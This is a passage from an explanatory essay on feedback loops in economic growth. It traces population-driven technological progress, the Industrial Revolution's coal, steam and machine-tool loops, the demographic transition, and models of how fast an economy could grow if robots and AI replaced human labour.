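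Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and calendars. The Australians were foragers, and the Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. They had once made bone tools but lost the skill. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If technology didn't depend on population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

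These odds overstate the evidence because they treat every order as equally likely. Large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so they could have moved ahead for that reason rather than because they had more inventors. A sample of five can't separate the two explanations. The losses in Tasmania are harder to explain by a lack of wild species, and they suggest that a very small population may struggle even to keep the techniques it has.

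The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than their sizes. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density, and that estimate is at the low end of those available, so a higher one would widen the gap. Kremer gets to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. To match the Old World, he also has to assume that population affects growth more than six times as strongly as in his main regression. He calls the assumptions behind this exercise "heroic" and is surprised that so crude a model does as well as it does.

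### Do ideas increase with the number of people?

The weakest assumption is probably that twice as many people make twice as much progress. Two inventors may find the same thing, or the easy discoveries may run out. But people in larger populations can specialise and learn from one another. Lenton and Scheffer add that invention also depends on existing knowledge, education, the problems people face and the prestige that inventors gain, none of which necessarily rises in proportion to population.

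Kremer was aware of the difficulty and adopted a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones. It can be written as:

growth rate of technology = gN^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much more progress a larger population makes, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0. If population still grows 3% for each 1% improvement in technology, growth accelerates when 3λ is greater than β. With λ and β both equal to 1, doubling the population still raises its growth rate by about 59%, compared with 100% in the simple model. Ideas could get considerably harder to find without stopping the acceleration, because each improvement in technology produced a much larger percentage increase in people.

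Kremer also considers why India and China had huge populations but comparatively little research. He suggests that poor people may have less opportunity to invent. That could explain differences between countries, but it wouldn't stop progress from speeding up over time if population grew while income per person stayed level. He accepts that institutions may matter more than population over shorter periods.

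### A loop gain of 0.25

Lenton and Scheffer give one number for the strength of the innovation loop, a gain of about 0.25, citing a 2008 article by the economist Matthew Baker that compared pre-industrial societies. Baker's earlier working paper on the same subject, *Technological Progress, Population Growth, Property Rights, and the Transition to Agriculture* (2005), explains the approach. Baker used data on population density, technology and environment in 186 societies and fitted separate relationships for farmers and foragers. He assumed that each society was in a steady state, so his estimates compare levels of population and technology rather than measure growth.

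The gain of a feedback loop is the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop. Suppose better soil allows a farming society to support 12% more people. With a gain of 0.25, the extra people's ideas let it support about another 3%, those people's ideas add 0.75%, and so on, with the total approaching 16%. The loop makes the original increase a third larger but can't keep growth going. At a gain of 1 or more, the additions wouldn't shrink and the population would keep growing.

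This seems to contradict Kremer. In his general equation, the corresponding gain is 3λ/β for a society that has to find new techniques to replace those it loses. He combined the historical pattern with modern growth rates to get λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which give a gain of 6. If both gains described the same loop, Kremer's would imply ever faster growth, while the earlier one would imply a quick return to equilibrium.

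Kremer's and Baker's results probably don't describe the same loop, because societies borrow ideas. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from the whole world. If a society gets most of its techniques from its neighbours, doubling its own population would do little for its technology, even if doubling everyone's would do a great deal. Comparing societies that are in contact therefore captures only the feedback within each one, which is why Kremer needed regions that had lost contact. The two results can both be right, but Baker's doesn't support the claim that growth under farming accelerated.

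Baker's comparison better explains what farming changed. Baker attributes roughly 10% of farming productivity to technological sophistication, but finds that technology made no difference to productivity in hunting and gathering. Better tools don't make a landscape grow more edible plants, and more efficient hunters can run out of animals sooner. The link from ideas to food was missing or very weak among foragers, so the whole loop was weak. Farming strengthened that link because people now controlled how much food the land produced. This fits the idea that a transition starts when a loop begins to produce an input that used to be fixed.

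The evidence is limited because most foragers in such samples lived in recent centuries and may not resemble those of 10,000 BC. Kremer's model also works without any such change, because it treats agriculture as one more improvement in A, produced by the same loop that had been running since people first made tools.

### Why farmers multiplied without getting richer

In both accounts, the innovation loop works together with a balancing loop. Suppose a new technique raises output by 10%. Income per person at first rises by 10%, so more children survive or families have more of them. As the population grows, each person has less land to work, and income per person falls. With α at two-thirds, it returns to its original level once the population has grown by 33%. Total output is then also 33% higher, but all of the gain goes to supporting the larger population. An economy that works this way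 is called Malthusian.

The level to which income returns can be above bare survival. Kremer allows it to differ between countries, since it depends on what encourages people to have children. Whatever the level, population keeps growing as long as income is above it.

Historical estimates broadly fit this pattern. Between AD 1 and 1500, population grew to two and a half times its size, while income per person rose by about a fifth in Maddison's figures. The confirmation is weak because the income figures are little better than guesses. Population growth over the whole farming era is much clearer, from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800.

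Malthusian pressure doesn't hold income exactly constant, because births take time to catch up. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population responds gradually, so it must grow faster to offset faster technical progress. People have more surviving children only if income is somewhat higher, so living standards rise slowly as progress speeds up.

Population growth also has a maximum. The highest worldwide rate in Kremer's figures is about 2% a year, in the 1960s. If 1% better technology supports 3% more people, population growth of 2% a year can use up the gains from technical progress of up to about 0.7% a year. Between AD 1 and 1600, population grew by 0.07% a year, which implies technical progress of only about 0.02% a year. Progress would have had to be nearly 30 times as fast before population growth could no longer use up the gains.

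## Which feedback loops drove the Industrial Revolution?

Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as in the previous 70 years. Crafts (2020) calculates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that in earlier centuries, such fast growth would have cut real wages (what workers could buy with their pay) by about 25%. Instead, real wages rose by about 12%. That's a small gain for 50 years, but it means that output had begun to grow faster than the population.

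Historians have mostly asked how the Industrial Revolution began. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, argues that they have neglected an equally important question: why growth didn't then stop, as all previous experience suggested it would. Feedback loops mainly help answer the second question, because a loop can keep growth going once it is running, but something else has to start the loop.

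### Coal and the limits of land

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, all expected growth to end because the supply of land was fixed. Land produced food, wool, leather and timber. Even metals depended on it, because smelting ore took a lot of heat, which ironmakers got from charcoal. Most mechanical power came from the muscles of people and animals, which needed food and fodder. Producing more of one thing therefore left less land for the others. According to the VoxEU article, Britain would have needed woodland over its entire surface to smelt with charcoal the amounts of iron that were normal by the mid-nineteenth century.

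Coal removed this limit because it contains energy that plants stored over millions of years. The historian E. A. Wrigley points out in *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016) that coal is a stock, while plants supply energy as a yearly flow. Miners could dig more each year without taking land from farmers, at least until the coal ran out. The growth rates and shares below come from Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, which VoxEU published.

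| Period | Growth in coal use per year | Coal's share of all energy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 to 1600–09 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 1600–09 to 1650–59 | 2.0% | 33% |
| 1650–59 to 1700–09 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 1700–09 to 1750–59 | 1.0% | 61% |
| 1750–59 to 1800–09 | 2.2% | 79% |
| 1800–09 to 1850–59 | 2.9% | 92% |

Coal use was growing by nearly 2% a year long before anyone built a steam engine, so steam can't have started that growth. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, an essay on the same data, attributes the early growth to demand for heat. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2010) links it to the growth of London, whose population rose from about 50,000 in 1500 to 200,000 in 1600. As the city grew, firewood and charcoal had to come from farther away. By 1580, charcoal cost twice as much as coal per unit of energy,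 which made it worthwhile to redesign fireplaces and workshops for the dirtier fuel.

The first successful steam engine appeared in 1712, but coal use grew more slowly over the next few decades than before. Its growth sped up only after 1750.

Coal and the shift from farming to manufacturing also weakened the balancing loop between population and income. In Kremer's model, extra people lower income less when land's share of output is smaller. In Crafts's figures, that share fell from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. If the stock of machines and buildings had grown in step with population while technology stayed the same, doubling the population would have cut income per person by 14% with the 1770 share, but by only 6% with the 1860 share. Crafts's estimate for earlier centuries implies a much larger effect, so these figures are better evidence that the loop weakened than of how much it weakened.

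In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) similarly find from English wages and population that the declining importance of land explains much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution.

### Coal, steam and iron

In the best-known account of the Industrial Revolution, steam engines drained coal mines, coal smelted iron, iron went into engines and railways, and railways opened up more mines. Lenton and Scheffer include these links in their diagrams of industrial growth.

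Deep mines flood, and a suction pump can't lift water more than about 30 feet. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 solved this problem. It filled a cylinder with steam and then squirted in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed a piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end raised a pump rod in the mine.

In 1727, an engine of this kind burned 44 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, turning only about half a percent of the coal's energy into useful work. Few people could afford to run one. Allen argues that the engine was profitable on a large scale only in Britain, because British coal mines needed draining and produced waste coal that nobody would buy.

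Once engines were running at the mines, engineers such as John Smeaton, James Watt and Richard Trevithick improved them. By 1847, the best pumping engines needed only 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and turned 6% to 7% of the coal's energy into work. A ten-horsepower engine running day and night would have burned nearly five tons of coal a day in 1727 and about a third of a ton in 1847. At that efficiency, the price of coal hardly mattered, so businesses could use steam almost anywhere.

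The link from coal to iron also took a long time to develop. Impurities in coal spoil iron, and ironmakers spent many decades trying to replace charcoal with coal before Abraham Darby succeeded in 1709. He used coke, which is coal baked to drive out most of the impurities. Steam engines, which were built with iron, later helped to make it. In 1776, one of Watt's first engines blew air into a furnace owned by the ironmaster John Wilkinson.

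Railways completed the loop. Coal and ore are so heavy that moving them justified investment in a transport network, and the same network could carry cotton to factories and finished goods to customers. The first major scheme, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830 (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*). Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of a year's national output.

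Steam spread through the rest of the economy slowly, as Crafts's figures for Britain show.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

The costs are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a typical Newcomen engine at a mine because mills didn't yet use steam engines in this way. Costs didn't fall between 1800 and 1830, although total horsepower more than quadrupled. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but they needed stronger boilers, and textile mills couldn't run them economically until the 1840s. For more than a century after Newcomen, using more engines did little to make engine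 power cheaper outside the mines. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so this loop was probably weak until about 1840.

Engines also used a small part of Britain's coal in this period. If every engine in 1800 had run for 12 hours a day and burned 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, together they would have used about 2 million tonnes that year, or roughly 15% of the coal in Wrigley's estimates. Most engines served mines and mills whose growth had other causes.

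### Machines that make accurate machines

Using machines to make more machines requires parts that fit together, as well as cheap iron and power. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam leaked past the piston because nobody could make a large cylinder that was truly round. Wilkinson solved the problem in 1775 with a boring mill that held the cutting tool on a rigid bar supported at both ends. Watt's engines could then work as he had designed them, and Wilkinson soon had one at his own ironworks.

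Around 1800, the engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws. A sliding mount held the cutting tool, and a master screw moved it at a steady rate while the metal turned. Before this, accuracy depended largely on how steady the worker's hand was. Lathes use screws to position their cutting tools, so an accurate lathe could make the parts for a more accurate one.

Machine tools are the clearest early example of a feedback loop in which machines make machines. They also fit the third kind of change in the feedback account, in which a loop starts to produce an input that used to come from outside it. Accurate work had required craftsmen, who took years to train. After Maudslay, machines could supply some of that accuracy, although people still designed and operated them.

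In a 1963 study of American toolmakers between 1840 and 1910, the economist Nathan Rosenberg explained how improvements spread from one industry to another. Firearms and sewing machines are very different products, but making either one involves drilling, turning, milling and grinding metal. A toolmaker who solved a problem for gun factories could sell the solution to sewing-machine factories, and later to makers of bicycles and cars. Each new group of customers also brought new problems to solve, so a larger market for tools led to better tools.

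Clockmaking had played a similar role in Britain. In 1656, clockmakers still marked out each gear by hand and cut its teeth with a file. Over the next few decades, they developed machines to do both jobs, which made gears cheaper and more accurate. Allen traces much of Britain's skill in building textile machinery to the gear and tool makers of southern Lancashire, who supplied the watch industry. Richard Arkwright hired clockmakers over a five-year period to design the gearing of his spinning machine, the water frame.

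The threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks, developed slowly while such skills were scarce. English documents mention the idea as early as 1636, according to an essay from Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history and future of technology. Early machines bruised the grain or broke down, and around 1800 one workman had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. A few years later, workshops set up to build steam engines were using the same precision tools to make threshing machines. Farmers adopted them widely only in the mid-nineteenth century, when railways could deliver them.

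### How much did growth speed up?

Growth in the early Industrial Revolution seems to have been much slower than economic historians long thought. In 1992, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published figures that imply output per worker grew by 0.38% a year between 1780 and 1830. At that pace, it would take more than 180 years to double. Wrigley, in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, describes how Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had concluded in the 1960s that growth rose sharply as soon as the new machines appeared. They estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830.

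Better data have since confirmed that growth was slow. The table shows Crafts's estimates of how much each factor contributed to the growth of national output, in percentage points a year. Productivity here means output per unit of labour, capital and land combined.

| Period | Labour | Capital | Land | Productivity | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.2% |
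| 1800–1830 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.6% |
| 1830–1860 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 2.3% |

The time output took to double fell from about 58 years to 30, but this fall took most of a century. One reason the change was slow is that the new technology reached only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers, and most farms and services had changed little.

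Steam's contribution was smaller still. Crafts estimated that cheaper steam power and more steam engines per worker together raised output per worker by 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 0.02% between 1800 and 1830. With railways included, the figure rose to 0.20% between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38% between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent. In a 2020 paper, Crafts put the peak at 0.41%. Steam doesn't seem to have helped other industries much before 1850 either. Inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Manchester and Birmingham to become large industrial centres.

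The coal, iron and steam loop therefore can't explain why British growth rose before 1830. It could still have been running then, because a fast-growing part of an economy has little effect on the total while it is small. Steam horsepower doubled every 14 years between 1760 and 1830, and then about every 13 years until 1907. Its growth rate didn't suddenly jump, but the same percentage increase mattered far more in 1870 than in 1800. This resembles how a new mode takes over in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

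That steady doubling doesn't prove that steam power drove its own growth. Mill owners bought engines with profits from cotton, and in 1870 mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power. Crafts also found that steam was never the dominant source of British growth.

However, his method counts only the growth in steam power per worker and the fall in its cost over time. Crafts notes that such calculations can't show how fast an economy would have grown without a technology. If flooding had stopped miners from going deeper, Britain would have lost much more than it spent on pumping.

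### Profit, markets and knowledge

Adam Smith described a loop that doesn't depend on any particular machine. Business owners invest their profits in more specialised ways of working, which reduce costs and raise profits, so the owners can invest again.

The growth estimates fit this loop better than they fit steam. Output growth rose by 1.1 percentage points between the first and last periods in the table, and capital accounts for more than half of that rise (0.63 points). Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860. Crafts finds that almost all of this gain came from landowners' share, while labour's share stayed close to 60%. Allen had earlier estimated that labour's share fell to 44.4% by 1860, which would have left more for profits.

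Reinvestment alone would normally lead to diminishing returns, with each extra machine adding less than the one before. Yet in Crafts's estimates the rate of profit rose from 9.8% in 1770 to 15.3% in 1800, and was 16.9% in 1860. The estimates are rough because Crafts counts everything left after wages and rents as profit. But if returns held up while capital grew by almost 3% a year, inventors must have kept finding profitable uses for it, and the investment loop would have depended on new knowledge.

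Smith's account also includes a demand loop, in which growing industries pay more wages and workers buy more goods. The evidence for this loop is weaker. Real earnings rose by only 14% between 1770 and 1830, so the average worker had little extra to spend. Lenton and Scheffer suggest that rising pay in the new industries offset falling pay in the old crafts. Handloom weavers' pay, for example, fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence by 1830 as power looms took over their work. The total market could still grow because the home population was growing and manufacturers were selling abroad.

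The remaining loop is the growth of knowledge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of invention died out, whereas in the Industrial Revolution each advance made further ones easier. As Crafts summarises his view, people increasingly used simple scientific methods to find out what worked, and shared the results. Engineers and craftsmen could then follow a breakthrough with many smaller improvements.

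The development of the steam engine shows how science and technology advanced each other. Galileo was considering how to drain mines when he began to suspect that air has weight. His secretary, Evangelista Torricelli, then invented the barometer and used it to measure that weight. In 1675, Denis Papin showed that condensing steam could make the atmosphere move a piston, and Newcomen used this principle to build a machine that drained mines. Engineers spent more than a century improving the engine through experience. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high-pressure steam saved fuel, and engine builders put much more effort into using it.

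Patents show a similar order of events. Among British patents from 1702 to 1841, half of the most important 0.5% had appeared by 1794, while half of all patents came after 1823. The breakthroughs were concentrated early, and a much larger number of ordinary improvements followed as productivity growth increased.

Lenton and Scheffer add two more loops. Successful inventors gained prestige, which encouraged others, and people learned by using machines. None of this shows that the knowledge loop was strong enough to accelerate by itself. Productivity growth roughly doubled between the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, but the population was also growing and more people could work as inventors and engineers, so some of the extra progress must have come from the extra effort.

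### Why it started in Britain

Steam-powered pumps and coke furnaces relied on ideas that were available in several countries. Allen argues that British businesses had the strongest reason to develop these technologies, because wages were high and energy was cheap. In the eighteenth century, a labourer in north-western Europe earned about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence. Labourers in much of southern and central Europe and in Asian cities earned barely enough. The Dutch also had high wages, but Britain had coalfields, and energy in Newcastle was cheaper than in any other city Allen compared.

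Suppose a machine saves a day's labour each day it runs and costs 6 pence a day to own. An employer who pays workers 8 pence a day saves 2 pence by using it, but one who pays 4 pence loses 2. Allen finds this pattern in the use of the spinning jenny, which let a woman spin a pound of coarse yarn in a couple of hours instead of a day. Britain had more than 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had only 900 in 1790. Later improvements saved so much labour and capital that spinning machines became profitable in low-wage countries too.

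High wages alone were not enough, since England also had them in the late Middle Ages and no industrial revolution followed. Allen attributes the difference to eighteenth-century Britain having more skilled people and better science. About 6% of English adults could sign their names in 1500, compared with 53% in 1800, and the steam engine relied on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure. Allen and Mokyr therefore differ partly in emphasis. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, an essay on Allen's book, says that Mokyr explains the supply of inventions and Allen explains the demand for them.

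Many economists give more weight to institutions. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament limited the king's power and protected property, which may have made investment safer. Allen objects that French taxes were lower than English ones and that property in France was, if anything, too secure. Landowners in Provence, for example, could block irrigation canals that would have benefited everyone, whereas Parliament could force the sale of land for canals and roads.

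The timing is also hard to reconcile with explanations that begin with the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Bouscasse and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, find no productivity growth in England before 1600, then growth of about 2% a decade until 1800. Growth therefore began almost a century before the revolution. It also began well before Newcomen's steam engine, which counts equally against steam as the original cause. Productivity growth increased again after 1810, to about 5% a decade, and better institutions could have contributed to that increase even if they didn't cause the first one.

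According to cultural explanations, the British were unusually rational, hard-working or willing to take commercial risks. Allen doubts this, and quotes an East India Company officer who in 1711 described Chinese merchants searching the coasts of Asia for profit. But culture may have mattered through something other than a general interest in trade. Lenton and Scheffer point to trust between business partners and to lenders who would wait years for a return. Both would have made it easier to develop machines that at first barely covered their costs.

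Colonies affected both the start of growth and its later course. Western European countries took land and raw materials from the Americas and forced enslaved people to produce cotton, sugar and tobacco. Lenton and Scheffer describe this as a reinforcing loop, because the wealth helped pay for further expansion. Imported cotton also eased the shortage of land at home, since British mills could make cloth without using British pasture. Allen argues that trade and empire created Britain's unusual economy. They made London and other cities grow, which raised wages, and the cities' demand for fuel built up the coal trade.

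These explanations are largely compatible, and we can't determine from one country's history how much each factor contributed. The order of events is clearer. Trade, cities, literacy and coal use were all growing before 1700, when the steam loop didn't exist and industrial investment was small. Engines, machine tools and railways then helped growth continue and spread beyond Britain.

### Fewer children and more schooling

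None of these loops would have made people steadily richer if population had kept growing as fast as output. During the Industrial Revolution, higher incomes still led families to have more children, and incomes rose only because output grew faster than population.

Later in the nineteenth century, this link reversed. Lenton and Scheffer, drawing on the economist Oded Galor's work, attribute the change to parents' decisions. New technology gave families more money to spend on children, but it also raised the wages an educated child could expect, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. Schooling in Europe rose dramatically over the century. In Britain, the number of children per woman fell from more than six to fewer than three over almost a century, and countries that industrialised later often made the same change in less than 25 years.

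The change weakened the Malthusian loop, because higher output no longer produced enough extra people to bring income back down. It also created a reinforcing loop in which better technology made education more valuable and better-educated people developed more technology. The change came after the Industrial Revolution was under way, so it helps explain how growth in living standards lasted, but not how that growth began.

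It also supports Davidson's explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, since extra output no longer led to extra inventors. Schooling could make up for that by turning more of the population into engineers and scientists, but the years people can spend in education and the share of them who can work in research are both limited.

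## How fast can machines multiply, with and without human labour?

Machine tools have helped make other machines for more than two centuries, yet growth in the leading industrial economies hasn't kept speeding up. Economists usually attribute this to the supply of workers, which doesn't grow just because there are more machines. Robots that could do any human job would change that, and several researchers have estimated how fast machines could then multiply.

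### Why machines alone bring diminishing returns

The usual explanation comes from a growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In its simplest form, output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponents are elasticities. One third is a conventional figure for capital, because its owners receive about a third of income. If capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, output rises by only about 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. A workshop that buys each worker a second lathe gets some extra work done, but workers can't run two lathes as well as they can run one.

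Machines also wear out. Suppose an economy has capital worth 300, produces 100 a year and invests 24 of it. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, 15 of the 24 replaces old machines and 9 adds to the stock, which grows by 3%. When the stock reaches 600, output is 126 and investment is about 30. But 5% of 600 is also 30, so all the investment goes to replacing old machines and growth stops.

In this model, the loop in which machines make machines has a strength of one third, so it can only amplify growth that comes from elsewhere. If technology improves by 1% a year and the workforce stays the same, output eventually grows by 1.5% a year, because some of the extra output goes into building more machines.

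### When machines also do the work

Now suppose that machines can do every job. Each new one adds to the workforce as well as to the stock of tools. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories should produce about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Todd, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, describes this as a widely accepted idea with empirical support. Output is then proportional to capital, and the stock of machines grows at this rate:

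growth rate = sv − d

Here v is the yearly output per unit of capital, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If a stock of machines produces half its own value a year (v = 0.5) and half of that output is reinvested (s = 0.5), the stock grows by 25% a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in about 2.8 years. If 5% of the machines wear out each year (d = 0.05), growth falls to 20% and the doubling time rises to about 3.5 years.

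The size of the stock doesn't appear in the formula, because the exponent p in the basic growth equation has risen from one third to 1. The growth rate is much higher but still constant, and it rises only if technology improves, for example by raising v. If v doubled from 0.5 to 1 in the example, the stock would grow 45% a year after wear and double in about a year and a half.

Constant returns also require that no important input is in fixed supply. If land or another fixed input had an elasticity of just 0.05, doubling everything else would raise output by 93% rather than 100%, and growth would gradually slow. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), finds that how much self-replicating machines speed up growth depends on such fixed inputs and on how well machines replace people.

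### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Robin Hanson, who proposed the sequence of growth modes, had already added machine workers to a Solow-type growth model in the 1990s. Hanson (1998) announced a first version under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers, which only help human workers, are a separate input.

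Hanson chose assumptions that he considered conservative. In his model, technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5% a year, whatever happens to the economy. Doubling all inputs less than doubles output, with elasticities of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for all other capital, including education. Computer prices halve every two years. Some simplifications favour faster growth, however, since capital never wears out and new machines are ready to use immediately.

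In this model, machine intelligence raises output growth from 4.3% to 45% a year and shortens the time output takes to double from 16 years to 18 months.

The jump has two causes. First, the economy now produces its own labour, which raises the loop strength from 0.52 to 0.77, so the loop multiplies outside improvements by 4.3 instead of 2.1. Second, falling computer prices matter far more, because computers now do all the work that people did. This effect accounts for most of the increase. If computer prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4.3% a year even with machine intelligence. The ability to copy workers is therefore not enough to produce his result without rapid improvement in computers.

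Hanson also tried a variation in which people keep a fifth of labour's original share, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. Output then doubles every 27 months. In another version, technology improves with experience, so producing more makes production better and cheaper. This makes the results extremely sensitive to how much of labour's share machines take over. At 3.6%, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 4%, growth never settles at a steady rate and keeps accelerating. Computers have probably taken over more human work than that since 1998 without any such effect, so these parameter values are hard to believe. Hanson used this version only as a demonstration.

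In the model, machine workers multiply faster than output, so output per worker falls, much as population growth held down incomes in farming societies. Wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices, unless people want some services that only humans can provide. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of capital.

### Von Neumann's theory of goods that make goods

Solow and Hanson treat machines as one or two kinds of capital, but real machines need steel, steel needs ore and electricity, and power stations need machines. The mathematician John von Neumann presented a general theory of an economy whose goods are used to make one another at Princeton in 1932. It was published in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945).

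Von Neumann's model economy consists of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others one period later. A worn machine counts as a different good from a new one. The model has no separate group of consumers (Peskin (2019), *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*). Workers' food and other necessities are inputs to production, and all other output is reinvested. He also assumed constant returns and an unlimited supply of labour and natural resources. He asked how fast the economy could grow if the output of every good had to grow at the same rate.

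Suppose an economy has only machines and steel, and nothing wears out. In a year, a machine in a steelworks makes 3 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a workshop turns 2 tonnes of steel into another machine. If the economy starts with 200 tonnes of steel and 200 machines, half of them in steelworks and half in workshops, then a year later it has 300 tonnes of steel and 300 machines. Both have grown by 50%, and they can do so again the next year.

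No other division of the machines gives faster growth. With 120 machines in steelworks and 80 in workshops, there is plenty of steel, but the number of machines grows by only 40%. With 80 in steelworks and 120 in workshops, the workshops use all 240 tonnes of steel that the steelworks make each year, so the supply of steel can't grow. The slowest-growing good limits the whole economy, and the best mix makes that good grow as fast as possible.

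Von Neumann proved that the available processes determine a single maximum growth rate, which equals the rate of interest. This rate is negative if the processes use up more than they produce.

The assumption about labour made this a theoretical exercise, because no economy can raise and train 50% more workers in a year. An economy that manufactured its workers would fit the theory much better.

### A growth rate from industrial statistics

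Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has applied von Neumann's method to the United States. He presents the results in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and in a more technical series. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if robots and computers replaced all human labour but other production methods stayed the same. He uses the 2017 input-output tables, which show how much each of 398 industries buys from every other, and estimates of the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. The fastest-growing mix contains far more machinery, metal production and heavy industry than the present economy.

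The table shows his results at two levels of factory use. "Emergency" means the output that factories could sustain in a national emergency, and the last column shows output with every plant running 168 hours a week. The figures allow for construction delays and for mining that requires twice as much capital as today.

| Use of output | Doubling time, emergency | Doubling time, nonstop |
|---|---|---|
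| All reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Partly consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference to how fast the economy grows. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can work almost all the time, so if its work is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would still double in just over two years at current levels of factory use. The time physical capital takes to reproduce itself limits growth much more than the cost of replacing workers does.

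Binder thinks today's economy grows slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out capital.

He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That is mostly right if full automation includes construction, mining and repair as well as office work. But he assumes the necessary AI and robots exist, so his calculation is not evidence that anyone will build them.

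A doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years would be roughly 9 to 16 times as fast as the latest doubling of world output, although Binder measures physical production, which isn't quite the same as output. In Roodman's series, the average doubling time fell about 43-fold between the farming era and the industrial era. Automation with today's production methods would therefore speed up growth less than industrialisation did, and matching that change would require better technology too.

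The change would also take time to become visible. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a small automated sector grows at its own fast rate while the rest of the economy invests in it. Suppose the sector starts with no capital, its capital grows by 59% a year, and it matches the existing economy once that capital is worth twice today's yearly output. It would catch up in about 7 years if 2% of today's output were invested in it every year, and in a little over 4 years if 10% were. A new mode takes over in the same way in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

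### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to speed up in three stages, though they describe their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, as a rough research note. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Then robot factories would build more robot factories. Finally, very small machines would build things close to the limits physics allows.

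Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly robot factories could double their capital. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it used. Human workers contributed roughly half of that value, but automated factories could also run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar expect skilful AI management to make production two to four times as fast, which brings the doubling time to about a year or less.

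The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. That is too optimistic, because rapidly increasing the number of robots requires new factories, and building them quickly costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

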